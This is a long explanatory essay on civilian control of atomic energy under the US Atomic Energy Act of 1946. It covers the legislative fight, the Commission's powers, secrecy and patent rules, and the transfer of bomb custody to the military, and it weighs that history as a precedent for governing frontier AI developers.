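# Civilian control of atomic energy after 1946 as a precedent for controlling frontier AI

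## What does civilian control mean, and why is 1946 cited in debates about AI?

Civilian control of atomic energy is the principle that civilian officials, not the armed forces, make decisions about nuclear weapons and the industry that makes them. In the United States it dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the 1946 Act), in which Congress transferred the wartime bomb programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission), a board of five civilians. People debating artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in that transfer because they too are dealing with a technology that may prove very dangerous, and they have not agreed on who should be in charge of it.

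### What the Army had built

The bomb programme began with the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which President Franklin Roosevelt formed in 1939 after being warned that an "extremely powerful bomb" might be possible. He feared that Germany would build one first. The committee first met on 21 October. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, it concluded after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 that the country could design, build and use a bomb in time to influence the war. Roosevelt gave the construction job to the Army, which passed it to its Corps of Engineers. The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the location of its New York headquarters, on 13 August 1942, according to the archived web history *The Manhattan Project*. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, a colonel and soon a general, in charge.

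Groves's organisation pursued two routes to a bomb at once, as the K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project* describes. It separated the rare form of uranium that can explode from the common form, and it used reactors to make plutonium, a metal that hardly exists in nature. The uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, while scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, most without knowing its purpose. Private contractors did much of the building and ran many of the plants, but the government owned the facilities and the Army directed the work.

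The project tested its first device in July 1945. On 6 August a single B-29 destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb, and three days later a second bomb struck Nagasaki. In a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda compares Hiroshima with the firebombing of Tokyo that March, in which more than 300 bombers killed more than 100,000 people. In his account, the change was that one aircraft could now carry that much destruction. By August 1945 the Army had working bombs, the factories to make more, and a supply of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactor fuel. The state already owned all of this, and the dispute that followed was over which part of the state should run it.

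### Four questions in one phrase

"Civilian control" was a campaign slogan before it was a legal arrangement. In 1945 and 1946 opponents of Army control formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, among the groups that backed the cause. Groups that different could agree on the phrase partly because it is vague. It runs together four questions:

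- Who develops the weapon? This covers the laboratories and factories, the people who work in them, and the choice of what to build next.
- Who holds it? The usual word is custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons or their nuclear parts.
- Who may order its use?
- Who watches the people who do these things, and with what power to stop them?

Custody of atomic weapons and the decision to use them can rest with different people, and in the American case they soon did. In July 1948 President Harry Truman, in a statement held by the Truman Library (1948), called research, development and custody "the proper functions of the civil authorities". He treated use separately, as a grave responsibility of the president. The 1946 Act contained no rule about use. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the president controlled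 use in practice because the Commission held the bombs and only the president could direct their transfer to the armed forces.

That link between possession and use did not last. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces acquired custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but they still could not use one without presidential authority, given directly or delegated. By then, civilian control had mostly ended if it means custody, but could be called intact if it means the right to order use. Both are correct uses of the phrase, so anyone using it should say which is meant.

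Civilian control does not guarantee accountability. A president is a civilian, and so is an unelected commissioner. Under the US practice of sole authority, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this practice and that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. These critics want a second civilian, rather than a general, to take part in the decision. An arrangement can therefore keep soldiers out of development, custody and launch decisions and still provide too little oversight of the civilians in charge.

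### Frontier AI and the companies that have it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Writers on regulation often include danger in the definition. For example, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Developers also need computing power, or "compute", which comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres with the electricity to run them. Training a model and serving it to millions of users both take a great deal of compute.

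People sometimes liken computing power to fissionable material, since both are physical, expensive and scarce. Panda thinks the comparison has serious limits. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and international inspectors can say in advance roughly how much of either is a worrying quantity. Nobody can do the same for chips, because the data and the training method also determine how dangerous a model is. Legislators have drawn lines anyway. A bill that Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in 2026, the ATOMIC Act, defines advanced AI by a training threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers perform. (KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) gives the figure as a rate per second, but it makes sense only as a total for a whole training run.)

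KSL names five companies that have probably used that much: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. All are American and none is state-owned. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) puts the number of firms in the race at around five, perhaps only two, and at most a dozen. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, estimate that Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by only a few months.

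The US government is a large customer of these companies. According to Fried's analysis for the Hudson Institute, in July 2025 Anthropic became the first of them allowed to run its models on classified government networks. By early 2026, however, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute over the terms. The Pentagon announced its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. According to Kampmark's *Perilous Surrender* (2026), it is intended for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors.

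The government has regulated AI only intermittently. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, which Ferguson reads as a conscious decision not to regulate. The federal office that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. On 2 June the president signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. The same month the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos, the magazine Persuasion reported. Fried describes the controls as temporary. On 29 September the White House announced another voluntary agreement, in which companies promised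 internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the agreement cannot be effectively enforced. The June episode shows that the government can stop a model when it wants to, but it did so with powers meant for exports, and no standing body was responsible for the decision.

A private company develops a frontier AI model and also holds it, unless it publishes the weights. The nuclear question of who may order a weapon's use applies less neatly to AI. Gibbons compares company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to a president with sole authority to order a nuclear strike, because one person can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The comparison is fair about how few people decide, but it is weaker because the decisions differ. As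 Gibbons acknowledges, the harm from a model comes later, through what other people do with it. A chief executive who releases a model leaves its use up to every customer, whereas a president who orders a strike chooses the target.

### What people want from the precedent

According to Gibbons, nuclear weapons are now the dominant analogy for AI and come up everywhere in policy debate. Much of the comparison concerns the wartime Manhattan Project as a model for building something fast. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The postwar settlement, which concerns who controls the technology once it exists, comes up less often and for a surprising variety of purposes.

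Some writers want to use the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules as a model for AI. The Act created a category of atomic information, Restricted Data, that is secret unless the government releases it, no matter who produced it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Act as "a ready precedent" for classifying sensitive AI research, even research done outside government, but says any such scheme must stay within the law. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* asks how the Act, as rewritten in 1954, applies to an AI system that works out how to build a nuclear weapon.

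Others draw opposite conclusions about ownership from the same history. The trade publication OODA Loop reports a proposal to revive the Commission's model, with the government owning the infrastructure and private firms operating it, but rejects the idea, calling the Commission "a cautionary tale against nationalization". Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into something like national laboratories under congressional oversight if the companies fail in the markets. The National Interest (2025) does not discuss 1946 and instead takes the 1954 rewrite as its model for a clear, central set of rules that encourages commercial development. In the November 2026 newsletter *Who should hold the keys?*, Berger (2026) relays the argument that the order of events mattered most, with federal control first and the market eight years later. Berger adds that control had a drawback, since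 the Soviet Union and Britain both started atomic power plants before the United States did.

These writers mostly agree about what happened, but they emphasize different provisions of a law that had many. It would help if they acknowledged that they are being selective.

They also share a difficulty, which is that Congress moved public property from one public body to another in 1946, but to do the equivalent for AI it would first have to take the property from its owners. Otherwise it would have to settle for regulating what they do with it. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks to discuss AI and nuclear risk. Several of them argued that the Manhattan Project analogy obscures the most important fact about AI today, which is that the US government is not the main builder and cannot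 manage the problem through central secrecy or direct state control.

### What researchers have compared so far

Academic work on the analogy is more systematic, and Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has reviewed it. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that mentioned "artificial intelligence" together with a nuclear keyword, then screened the results by title, abstract and introduction. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy. Hatz excluded those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI. The final set had 43 studies, including some found through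 reference lists.

Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development and governance of a transformative technology. Studies in this area examine the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war, or the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal at the United Nations to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The second is international security and strategy, where studies adapt ideas about arms races and deterrence. Under one proposal, rival powers would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is the model most often proposed and most often criticised. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, which covers safety thresholds, audits, liability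 and accident reporting, and draws lessons from nuclear power and other risky industries such as aviation.

Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ but denies that the differences make the comparison useless, a common complaint about this work. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private firms dominate it, and governments do not agree on its risks. An analogy can still supply concepts for thinking about rivalry. It can also serve as a warning: one of the studies uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until the last moment on the assumption that secrecy would preserve a lead. And it can widen the range of options that people are willing to discuss, since serious officials in 1946 did propose giving up a national monopoly on the bomb. These uses do not require close similarity, as directly copying a policy would.

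This seems right, but the standard is easy to meet, because Hatz counts even the discovery that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson. Hardly any comparison could fail by that standard. A more demanding test is whether the history changes what someone ought to do about AI. A group at RWTH Aachen University takes a stricter view, saying that history "does not provide blueprints" and that people can mainly learn from it how others came to agree on rules under uncertainty.

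None of Hatz's four areas covers who controls the technology domestically. The studies of early governance cover the right years but focus on physicists and the United Nations. Those on domestic safety take their models from bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of reactors that others run. Hatz's search terms may partly explain the gap, because most of the example keywords, such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", concern international issues. A 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which Hatz discusses under international security, comes closest to being an exception. It compared how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, including its dealings with commercial interests.

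## What did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up, and how did it pass?

The Army kept running the bomb programme under wartime arrangements for sixteen months after the war, and only Congress could replace these with a permanent system. The War Department had a bill ready by October 1945 and wanted a quick vote. Opponents of that bill largely wrote the law that passed ten months later, with amendments from legislators who thought the opponents had gone too far.

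### The War Department's bill

Work on the bill began before Hiroshima. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed an Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Most of its members were civilians, among them Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research. According to the National WWII Museum, the committee worked on legislation with Kenneth Royall, a general in the War Department, and William Marbury, a private lawyer whom the department consulted. Their draft provided for a board of nine commissioners with a strong military presence. The Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project describes the planned board's responsibilities as very similar to those of the wartime organisation.

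Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the congressional version, and on 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass it. The Department of Energy reports that the affected agencies had already approved the bill, but the museum reports that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had.

The May-Johnson bill would have given a part-time commission sole custody of the raw materials, plants, technical information, patents and contracts involved in making fissionable material. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have done the daily work. Civilians would normally fill both posts, but the president could appoint military officers if he declared a security threat. Anyone who broke the secrecy rules risked a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison, though the museum's account puts the prison term at five years.

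Truman's message presented the bill as a step towards civilian control. That description had some basis, because the Army would have handed the programme to a new commission. But officers could have sat on the commission and managed its daily work. Opponents called this military control, although it would be more exact to say that the bill did nothing to prevent military control.

### The scientists' campaign

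May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, mostly with witnesses close to the War Department. Three scientists who had worked on the bomb, Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and May agreed to a second day on 18 October.

At that hearing Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, warned that such strict rules would keep young people out of the field. Szilard also brought a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who complained that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else for how they enforced policy, and that their security regulations could hide their decisions from critics. This complaint about accountability would have applied equally to an all-civilian board.

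Secrecy bothered the scientists at least as much as military control did. Time magazine reported that they thought the bill reflected an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon, while they saw it as a frontier of knowledge. They wanted to publish again and talk to colleagues abroad. Many also hoped for international control of the bomb, and thought an American law built around military secrets would make that harder to negotiate.

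The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Three of the most senior physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, found it acceptable, with some misgivings. Opposition was strongest among staff at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories. In November the opponents formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), the Chicago group also recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, who argued that the government should not support a bill that settled in advance how research was best done.

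An organisation of that size could not have stopped a bill that the president wanted without help. Unions, farmers and women's groups took up the cause, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold the bill up in the Senate. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, then gave Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, mainly that it neglected research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

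### McMahon's committee and the case for the Army

Vandenberg tried and failed to create a special committee of both houses. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, then won approval for a Senate committee and became its chairman. Condon served as its scientific adviser. The senators spent much of November and December learning physics and held daily hearings until 20 December, when McMahon introduced his own bill.

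The first version of McMahon's bill provided for five full-time commissioners, who would control the production of fissionable material and make and store the weapons. McMahon, helped by scientists, gave the armed forces no part in running the programme. *The President and the Bomb* describes this version as stressing research and openness and broadly matching what the Manhattan Project scientists wanted.

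Leslie Groves, who still commanded the Manhattan Project, opposed the McMahon bill when hearings resumed in January 1946. He thought its security provisions were weak and that it gave the military too small a role, and he objected to giving civilians custody of the weapons. He also thought part-time service would attract more eminent commissioners, presumably because people like Bush and Conant would not give up their other posts to serve full-time.

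Groves had allies with scientific standing, and their view was reasonable that winter. At the October hearing, Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University had said that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it". Bush argued that every nation would try to match the United States in something so powerful. After hearing from the industrialists who built the plants, the Interim Committee had concluded that the American lead over the Soviet Union was between three and ten years. If the lead was that short, a new board might waste much of it learning the job. Civilian custody of the bombs also posed a practical problem, because the armed forces would have to collect them before using them, and the handover might fail in an emergency.

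Groves was right that the lead was temporary, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But that does not show that officers would have managed the laboratories better than civilians, and the security argument was weaker than anyone in Washington knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the British mission at Los Alamos, had been passing information to the Soviet Union since 1942. He continued throughout the years of Army control and was not caught until 1949. Groves's strongest argument was about custody, because it concerned a task that only the armed forces would have to do.

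### The spy scare, the amendments and the vote

In February 1946 the Canadian authorities detained a group of suspected Soviet spies, acting on documents from Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. The affair also implicated Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic programme in Canada and who later pleaded guilty to passing secrets. It made the openness McMahon wanted much harder to defend, even though the leak had happened under wartime controls and so was poor evidence that civilians would be careless.

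McMahon's bill had given the armed forces no formal link to the Commission. In the spring, Groves persuaded Vandenberg, who had delayed the Army's bill the previous autumn, to propose an amendment creating a military committee that the Commission had to consult. This was the Army's main gain that spring. Other amendments tightened the rules on secrecy, and the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 1 June.

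The House was less friendly to the bill. Helen Gahagan Douglas, the California Democrat who sponsored it there, had to answer the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She replied that the American advantage in weapons was temporary and that the bill would help the country keep its lead in research. The House voted for the death penalty for unauthorised disclosure of atomic information. It also replaced the Senate's section on patents with one that protected inventors' property rights and provided no means of keeping atomic inventions secret. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, by James Newman and Byron Miller, points out the contrast. Newman had been counsel to McMahon's committee and Miller a lawyer in Snyder's office, so they were not neutral, but the two votes are difficult to reconcile.

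The House passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. A conference committee of both chambers then removed most of the substantive House amendments. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in favour of the Senate's patent section. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a blog post hostile to Millikin, quotes Miller's more favourable account, in which Millikin studied the House's objections and decided that only the Senate's section would preserve secrecy in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop. The final bill kept the Senate's patent section and a death penalty. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

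### What the government owned

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as Congress passed it, has 21 sections. Section 1 states that nobody could yet determine how atomic energy would affect society and that any legislation would need revising, but the rest of the law is firm.

Section 4 made the Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce fissionable material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could operate the government's plants under contract, as they had during the war, but they had to accept frequent inspection and could not subcontract any work without permission.

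Section 5 made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. A laboratory could hold some for research, but never enough for a weapon, and the Commission still owned it. The rules for uranium ore were looser. A mining company could own a deposit and mine it, but needed a licence to transfer the ore after extracting it. The Commission could not demand reports that would discourage prospectors.

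Industrial uses also needed a licence, and the Commission could issue one only after it had reported on the proposed use to Congress, through the president, and 90 days of the session had passed. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, apart from small-scale research. Because a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, this rule in effect barred private companies from owning nuclear power stations until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

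In 1945, supporters of the May-Johnson bill and the scientists who opposed it largely agreed on a government monopoly. The bill, like the 1946 Act, provided for one, and Groves, Bush and Conant had told the House that only government control could prevent misuse. The scientists wanted freer research, but they were not campaigning for private ownership of the plants.

### The commissioners and the committees around them

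The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one of them as chairman. The first five would serve two years unless reappointed. After that, terms lasted five years and were staggered, so that a president would normally fill one seat a year and could not replace the whole board at once.

The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court had held that the same words in the law on the Federal Trade Commission prevented a president from dismissing a commissioner merely because they disagreed about policy. The atomic energy commissioners therefore had some independence from the president who appointed them, although they depended on his instructions on weapons (see section 6).

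The Act did not require the commissioners to be civilians. It barred them from any other "business, vocation, or employment", which in practice kept out serving officers, but one of the first commissioners, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral during the war. The Act used the phrase "from civilian life" only for the General Advisory Committee, which advised on scientific and technical matters and could not make decisions. The president appointed its nine members for six-year terms, and it had to meet at least four times a year.

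The president also appointed a general manager, who ran the staff and oversaw four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. The law required the director of military application to be a member of the armed forces, so an officer would head the weapons work inside the civilian agency, under the commissioners' direction.

The Army had sought a share in control but was left with the Military Liaison Committee. The secretaries of war and the navy decided the committee's size and chose its members. The Commission had to consult it and keep it fully informed on all matters that the committee "deems to relate to military applications", including the manufacture and storage of bombs. This was generous to the military, because its officers could decide which subjects concerned them. The services, in turn, had to keep the Commission fully informed about their own atomic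 work.

If they objected to something that the Commission had done, planned or failed to do, they could appeal in stages:

- The committee first had to conclude that the matter was adverse to the lawful responsibilities of the War or Navy Department.
- It could then refer the matter to the two secretaries, who were civilians.
- If either secretary agreed, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

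The officers had a way to appeal to the president that the Commission could not block, though they could not veto a decision and nothing in the section suspended the Commission's action during an appeal. Being able to appeal may have been worth more than a few seats on the board, where the other members could have outvoted them.

Congress provided for its own supervision with a Joint Committee, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

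### Section 6 and the Army's legal position

Section 6 authorised the Commission to research and manufacture atomic weapons. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent and direction, which he had to renew at least once a year. Under section 4 he also set how much fissionable material would be produced each year, so the commissioners managed the industry but could not decide the size of the arsenal.

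The president could direct the Commission to deliver weapons or material to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary for national defence, or to let the forces make their own weapons. The section of the Act that gave him this power has no rule on how the weapons could be used.

The rest of section 6 made it a crime for any "person" to manufacture, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. Section 18 defined "person" to include the United States government and all its agencies except the Commission, so the ban applied to the War Department as well as to private companies. That definition made the ban probably the Act's strongest statement of civilian control. The Army, which had built every atomic bomb in the world, could not lawfully make another unless the president told the Commission to permit it.

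### Restricted Data

The section that McMahon's draft called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information" in the Act, and its contents changed to match. The Act defined Restricted Data as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or its use to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. Ordinary classification, by contrast, starts when an official decides that a document is secret. Because the definition covered "all data", the rule extended to scientists who had never dealt with the government.

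The penalties depended on the offender's state of mind. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the intent was to injure the United States, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had "reason to believe" the disclosure would do either faced up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. Someone with neither the intent nor reason to believe this committed no offence under these clauses, which protected scientists, though few would have wanted to rely on that defence before a jury.

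The Act required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of every prospective employee of the Atomic Energy Commission, and of every contractor's employee who would see Restricted Data. People already on the Manhattan Project could keep working while the FBI investigated them. The Act also banned any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime research.

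### Patents and compensation

An inventor gets exclusive patent rights by publishing a description of the invention that is full enough for a skilled person to copy it. A patent on a method of making plutonium would therefore publish instructions for making it. Newman and Miller thought this meant Congress had to choose between patent rights and secrecy. They thought the obvious compromise, permanently secret patents, was absurd because nobody could sensibly conduct a lawsuit over one.

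The Manhattan Project had tried something similar. Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer and the government's chief adviser on wartime patents, told McMahon's committee that patent applications covered the bombs themselves and that he kept the papers in "separate safes" at the Patent Office. When McMahon asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb, Lavender said the government would be at a disadvantage if another inventor filed first.

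Congress set different patent rules depending on how an invention was used. It abolished patents on anything useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. If an invention had other uses, the owner lost the rights only for those two purposes. Newman and Miller cite the high-vacuum pump, which helps separate uranium but is also useful in ordinary industry. Its maker kept the patent against industrial competitors, but the Commission could license another firm to make pumps for its plants. Patents no longer restricted the use of devices in nuclear research. Patents on civilian uses of atomic energy survived, but the Commission could require owners to license them for a reasonable royalty.

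The practical loss to inventors was smaller than this may suggest. Nobody could build a plutonium plant privately, so a patent on one would have been worth little except as a claim for payment, which the Act provided. An owner who lost an existing patent was entitled to just compensation, and the inventor of a new weapon device could apply for an award. The Commission set the price for other property it took under sections 5 and 11, such as ore or land containing it. An owner who thought the price too low received half of it at once and could sue for the remainder.

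### What the scientists won and what they lost

The scientists' complaints about the May-Johnson bill had concerned soldiers and secrecy, and the final law treated the two very differently.

| Issue | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Nine part-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners |
| Daily management | Administrator and deputy, who could be officers | General manager, with Senate consent |
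| Place of the armed forces | Strong presence on the board | Liaison committee with appeal to the president; an officer directs military applications |
| Penalties for disclosure | Ten years and $100,000, according to the Department of Energy | Up to death, if the offender meant to injure the United States |
| Plants and fissionable material | Government monopoly | Government monopoly |

They won most of what they wanted on military control. They also secured requirements that the Commission support independent research and supply material for it, and that research contracts not restrict publication beyond what the law required. Section 8 gave them a provision that any conflicting part of the Act would lose its force if the country joined an international control arrangement. This looked important in August 1946, when the United Nations was discussing international control, but no such arrangement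 followed.

The scientists lost badly on secrecy. In October they had thought ten years in prison excessive, but the law enacted the following August included the death penalty. The President and the Bomb says that late changes defeated some of their aims. That seems closer to the truth than the National WWII Museum's conclusion that they succeeded in their broader mission and that the restrictions on sharing knowledge became looser, which is hard to reconcile with section 10. The severe penalties made political sense because they let legislators who had agreed to take the bomb away from the Army during a spy scare reassure themselves and their voters.

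### Why the monopoly seemed exceptional

People at the time knew that the Act was unusual. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes a member of the Commission who thought that Congress had never before, in peacetime, created an agency "vested with such sweeping authority". Newman and Miller called the patent rules "a unique pattern among American institutions". The New Republic (1947) described the Commission and everything it controlled as the biggest industrial enterprise in the United States, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel.

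The Act also departed from the usual American practice of leaving powerful industries in private hands and regulating them. Congress outlawed private ownership of fissionable material, including any yet to be produced, and cancelled existing patents. It extended official secrecy to private research. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the industry, licensed everyone else in it and decided what the public could know about it. Congress allowed the Commission to account for parts of its budget by its own certification alone. Yet the Act declared a policy of "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" and instructed the Commission to refuse licences that would help a private monopoly to grow.

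The law was severe, but it met little resistance from owners because the government already owned the plants. Witnesses told McMahon's committee that the inventors had also assigned all the principal patent applications to the government.

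## Who physically held the bombs after 1946?

In the last weeks of 1946 the Army handed every atomic weapon in the country to the Commission. The War Department had asked to keep some bombs and fissionable material, but the commissioners saw no need to decide then. By the middle of 1959 the armed forces held about two-thirds of a stockpile that had grown almost a thousandfold. Truman and Eisenhower made this change without a vote in Congress, through a series of directives under section 6 of the 1946 Act, which let the president deliver weapons to the forces. Congress left the president's power in place when it rewrote the law in 1954.

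### A stockpile of parts

On 3 April 1947 the commissioners went to the White House to report on what they had inherited. Their written report left a blank for the number of weapons, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, told Truman aloud that there were about 13. Nobody had assembled any of them, and the country had no team competent to do it. Truman was shocked, according to the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

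The bombs of those years had two parts, a casing with explosives and electronics and a smaller capsule, which was a ball of fissionable material. Without the capsule, the rest could not produce a nuclear explosion. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that in early 1948 war planners could count on only two assembly teams, each able to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours.

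The Commission had custody of the bombs, but the military had a role at the storage sites from the start. In January 1947 the services created the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, first under Groves, to train crews and guard the stockpile.

### The request of July 1948

In November 1947 General Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

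The two sides debated custody in New Mexico the following May. Bradbury said that his staff also found ways to improve the bombs by inspecting them in storage. General Kenneth Nichols, who had taken over the Special Weapons Project from Groves, said that men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who now chaired the Liaison Committee, concluded that the armed forces could already do everything custody involved except the inspections that contributed to research. He proposed transferring the stockpile to them and giving the Commission access for those inspections. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas, a concession that became important two years later.

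The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin on 24 June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, formally asked Truman for custody of the whole stockpile. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, sets out Forrestal's four arguments:

- Dividing control between two organisations risked confusion and delay in a surprise attack.
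- Crews could become familiar with the bomb, and confident in it, only by constantly inspecting and handling it.
- The forces could store bombs in the places from which they could deliver them fastest.
- Military experience with the weapons would improve later designs.

Lilienthal repeated the technical case but relied mainly on principle. Forrestal's diary entry for the day, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records Lilienthal's objection that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because it had the widest international and diplomatic implications. Nobody had told the services whether they could use the bomb in a war, or against what targets, and Lilienthal suspected they were pressing the custody question to get an answer as well as storage rights.

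The military side argued its case badly. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after salesmen complain. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. A week earlier, by Forrestal's account, Truman had said that he would not let "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" decide when to drop a bomb.

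Truman refused the request two days after the meeting. He cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal recorded that Truman had also privately cited the coming election and said they could look at the matter again afterwards. Truman won but did not change his mind. In April 1949 he told the General Advisory Committee that the question would stay decided for as long as he had anything to do with it. Rivalry among the services probably hardened his view. His budget director, James Webb, had watched him reprimand the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, in May 1948, and dreaded giving the bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

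The Commission's technical argument was good in 1948, but it would hold only until the services had trained enough people, which they promptly set out to do. Forrestal's argument about familiarity could be answered similarly, since crews could practise on casings without holding live weapons. Only Forrestal's argument about speed and Lilienthal's about principle lasted.

### Casings abroad, capsules at home

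Because the capsule was removable, Truman could give way gradually. In March 1950 the Commission itself proposed handing over the non-nuclear parts of the stockpile, and on 14 June Truman transferred 90 casings for training. North Korea invaded the South eleven days later. The Joint Chiefs feared the attack might be a distraction before a Soviet move on Europe and asked to store casings in Britain. Truman agreed in July. By the end of the month 89 sets were there, and the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received 15 in August. The capsules stayed with the Commission in the United States, ready to follow by fast aircraft. The Commission gave up little under this arrangement, and the Air Force was spared its hardest transport job because the casing was by far the bulkier part.

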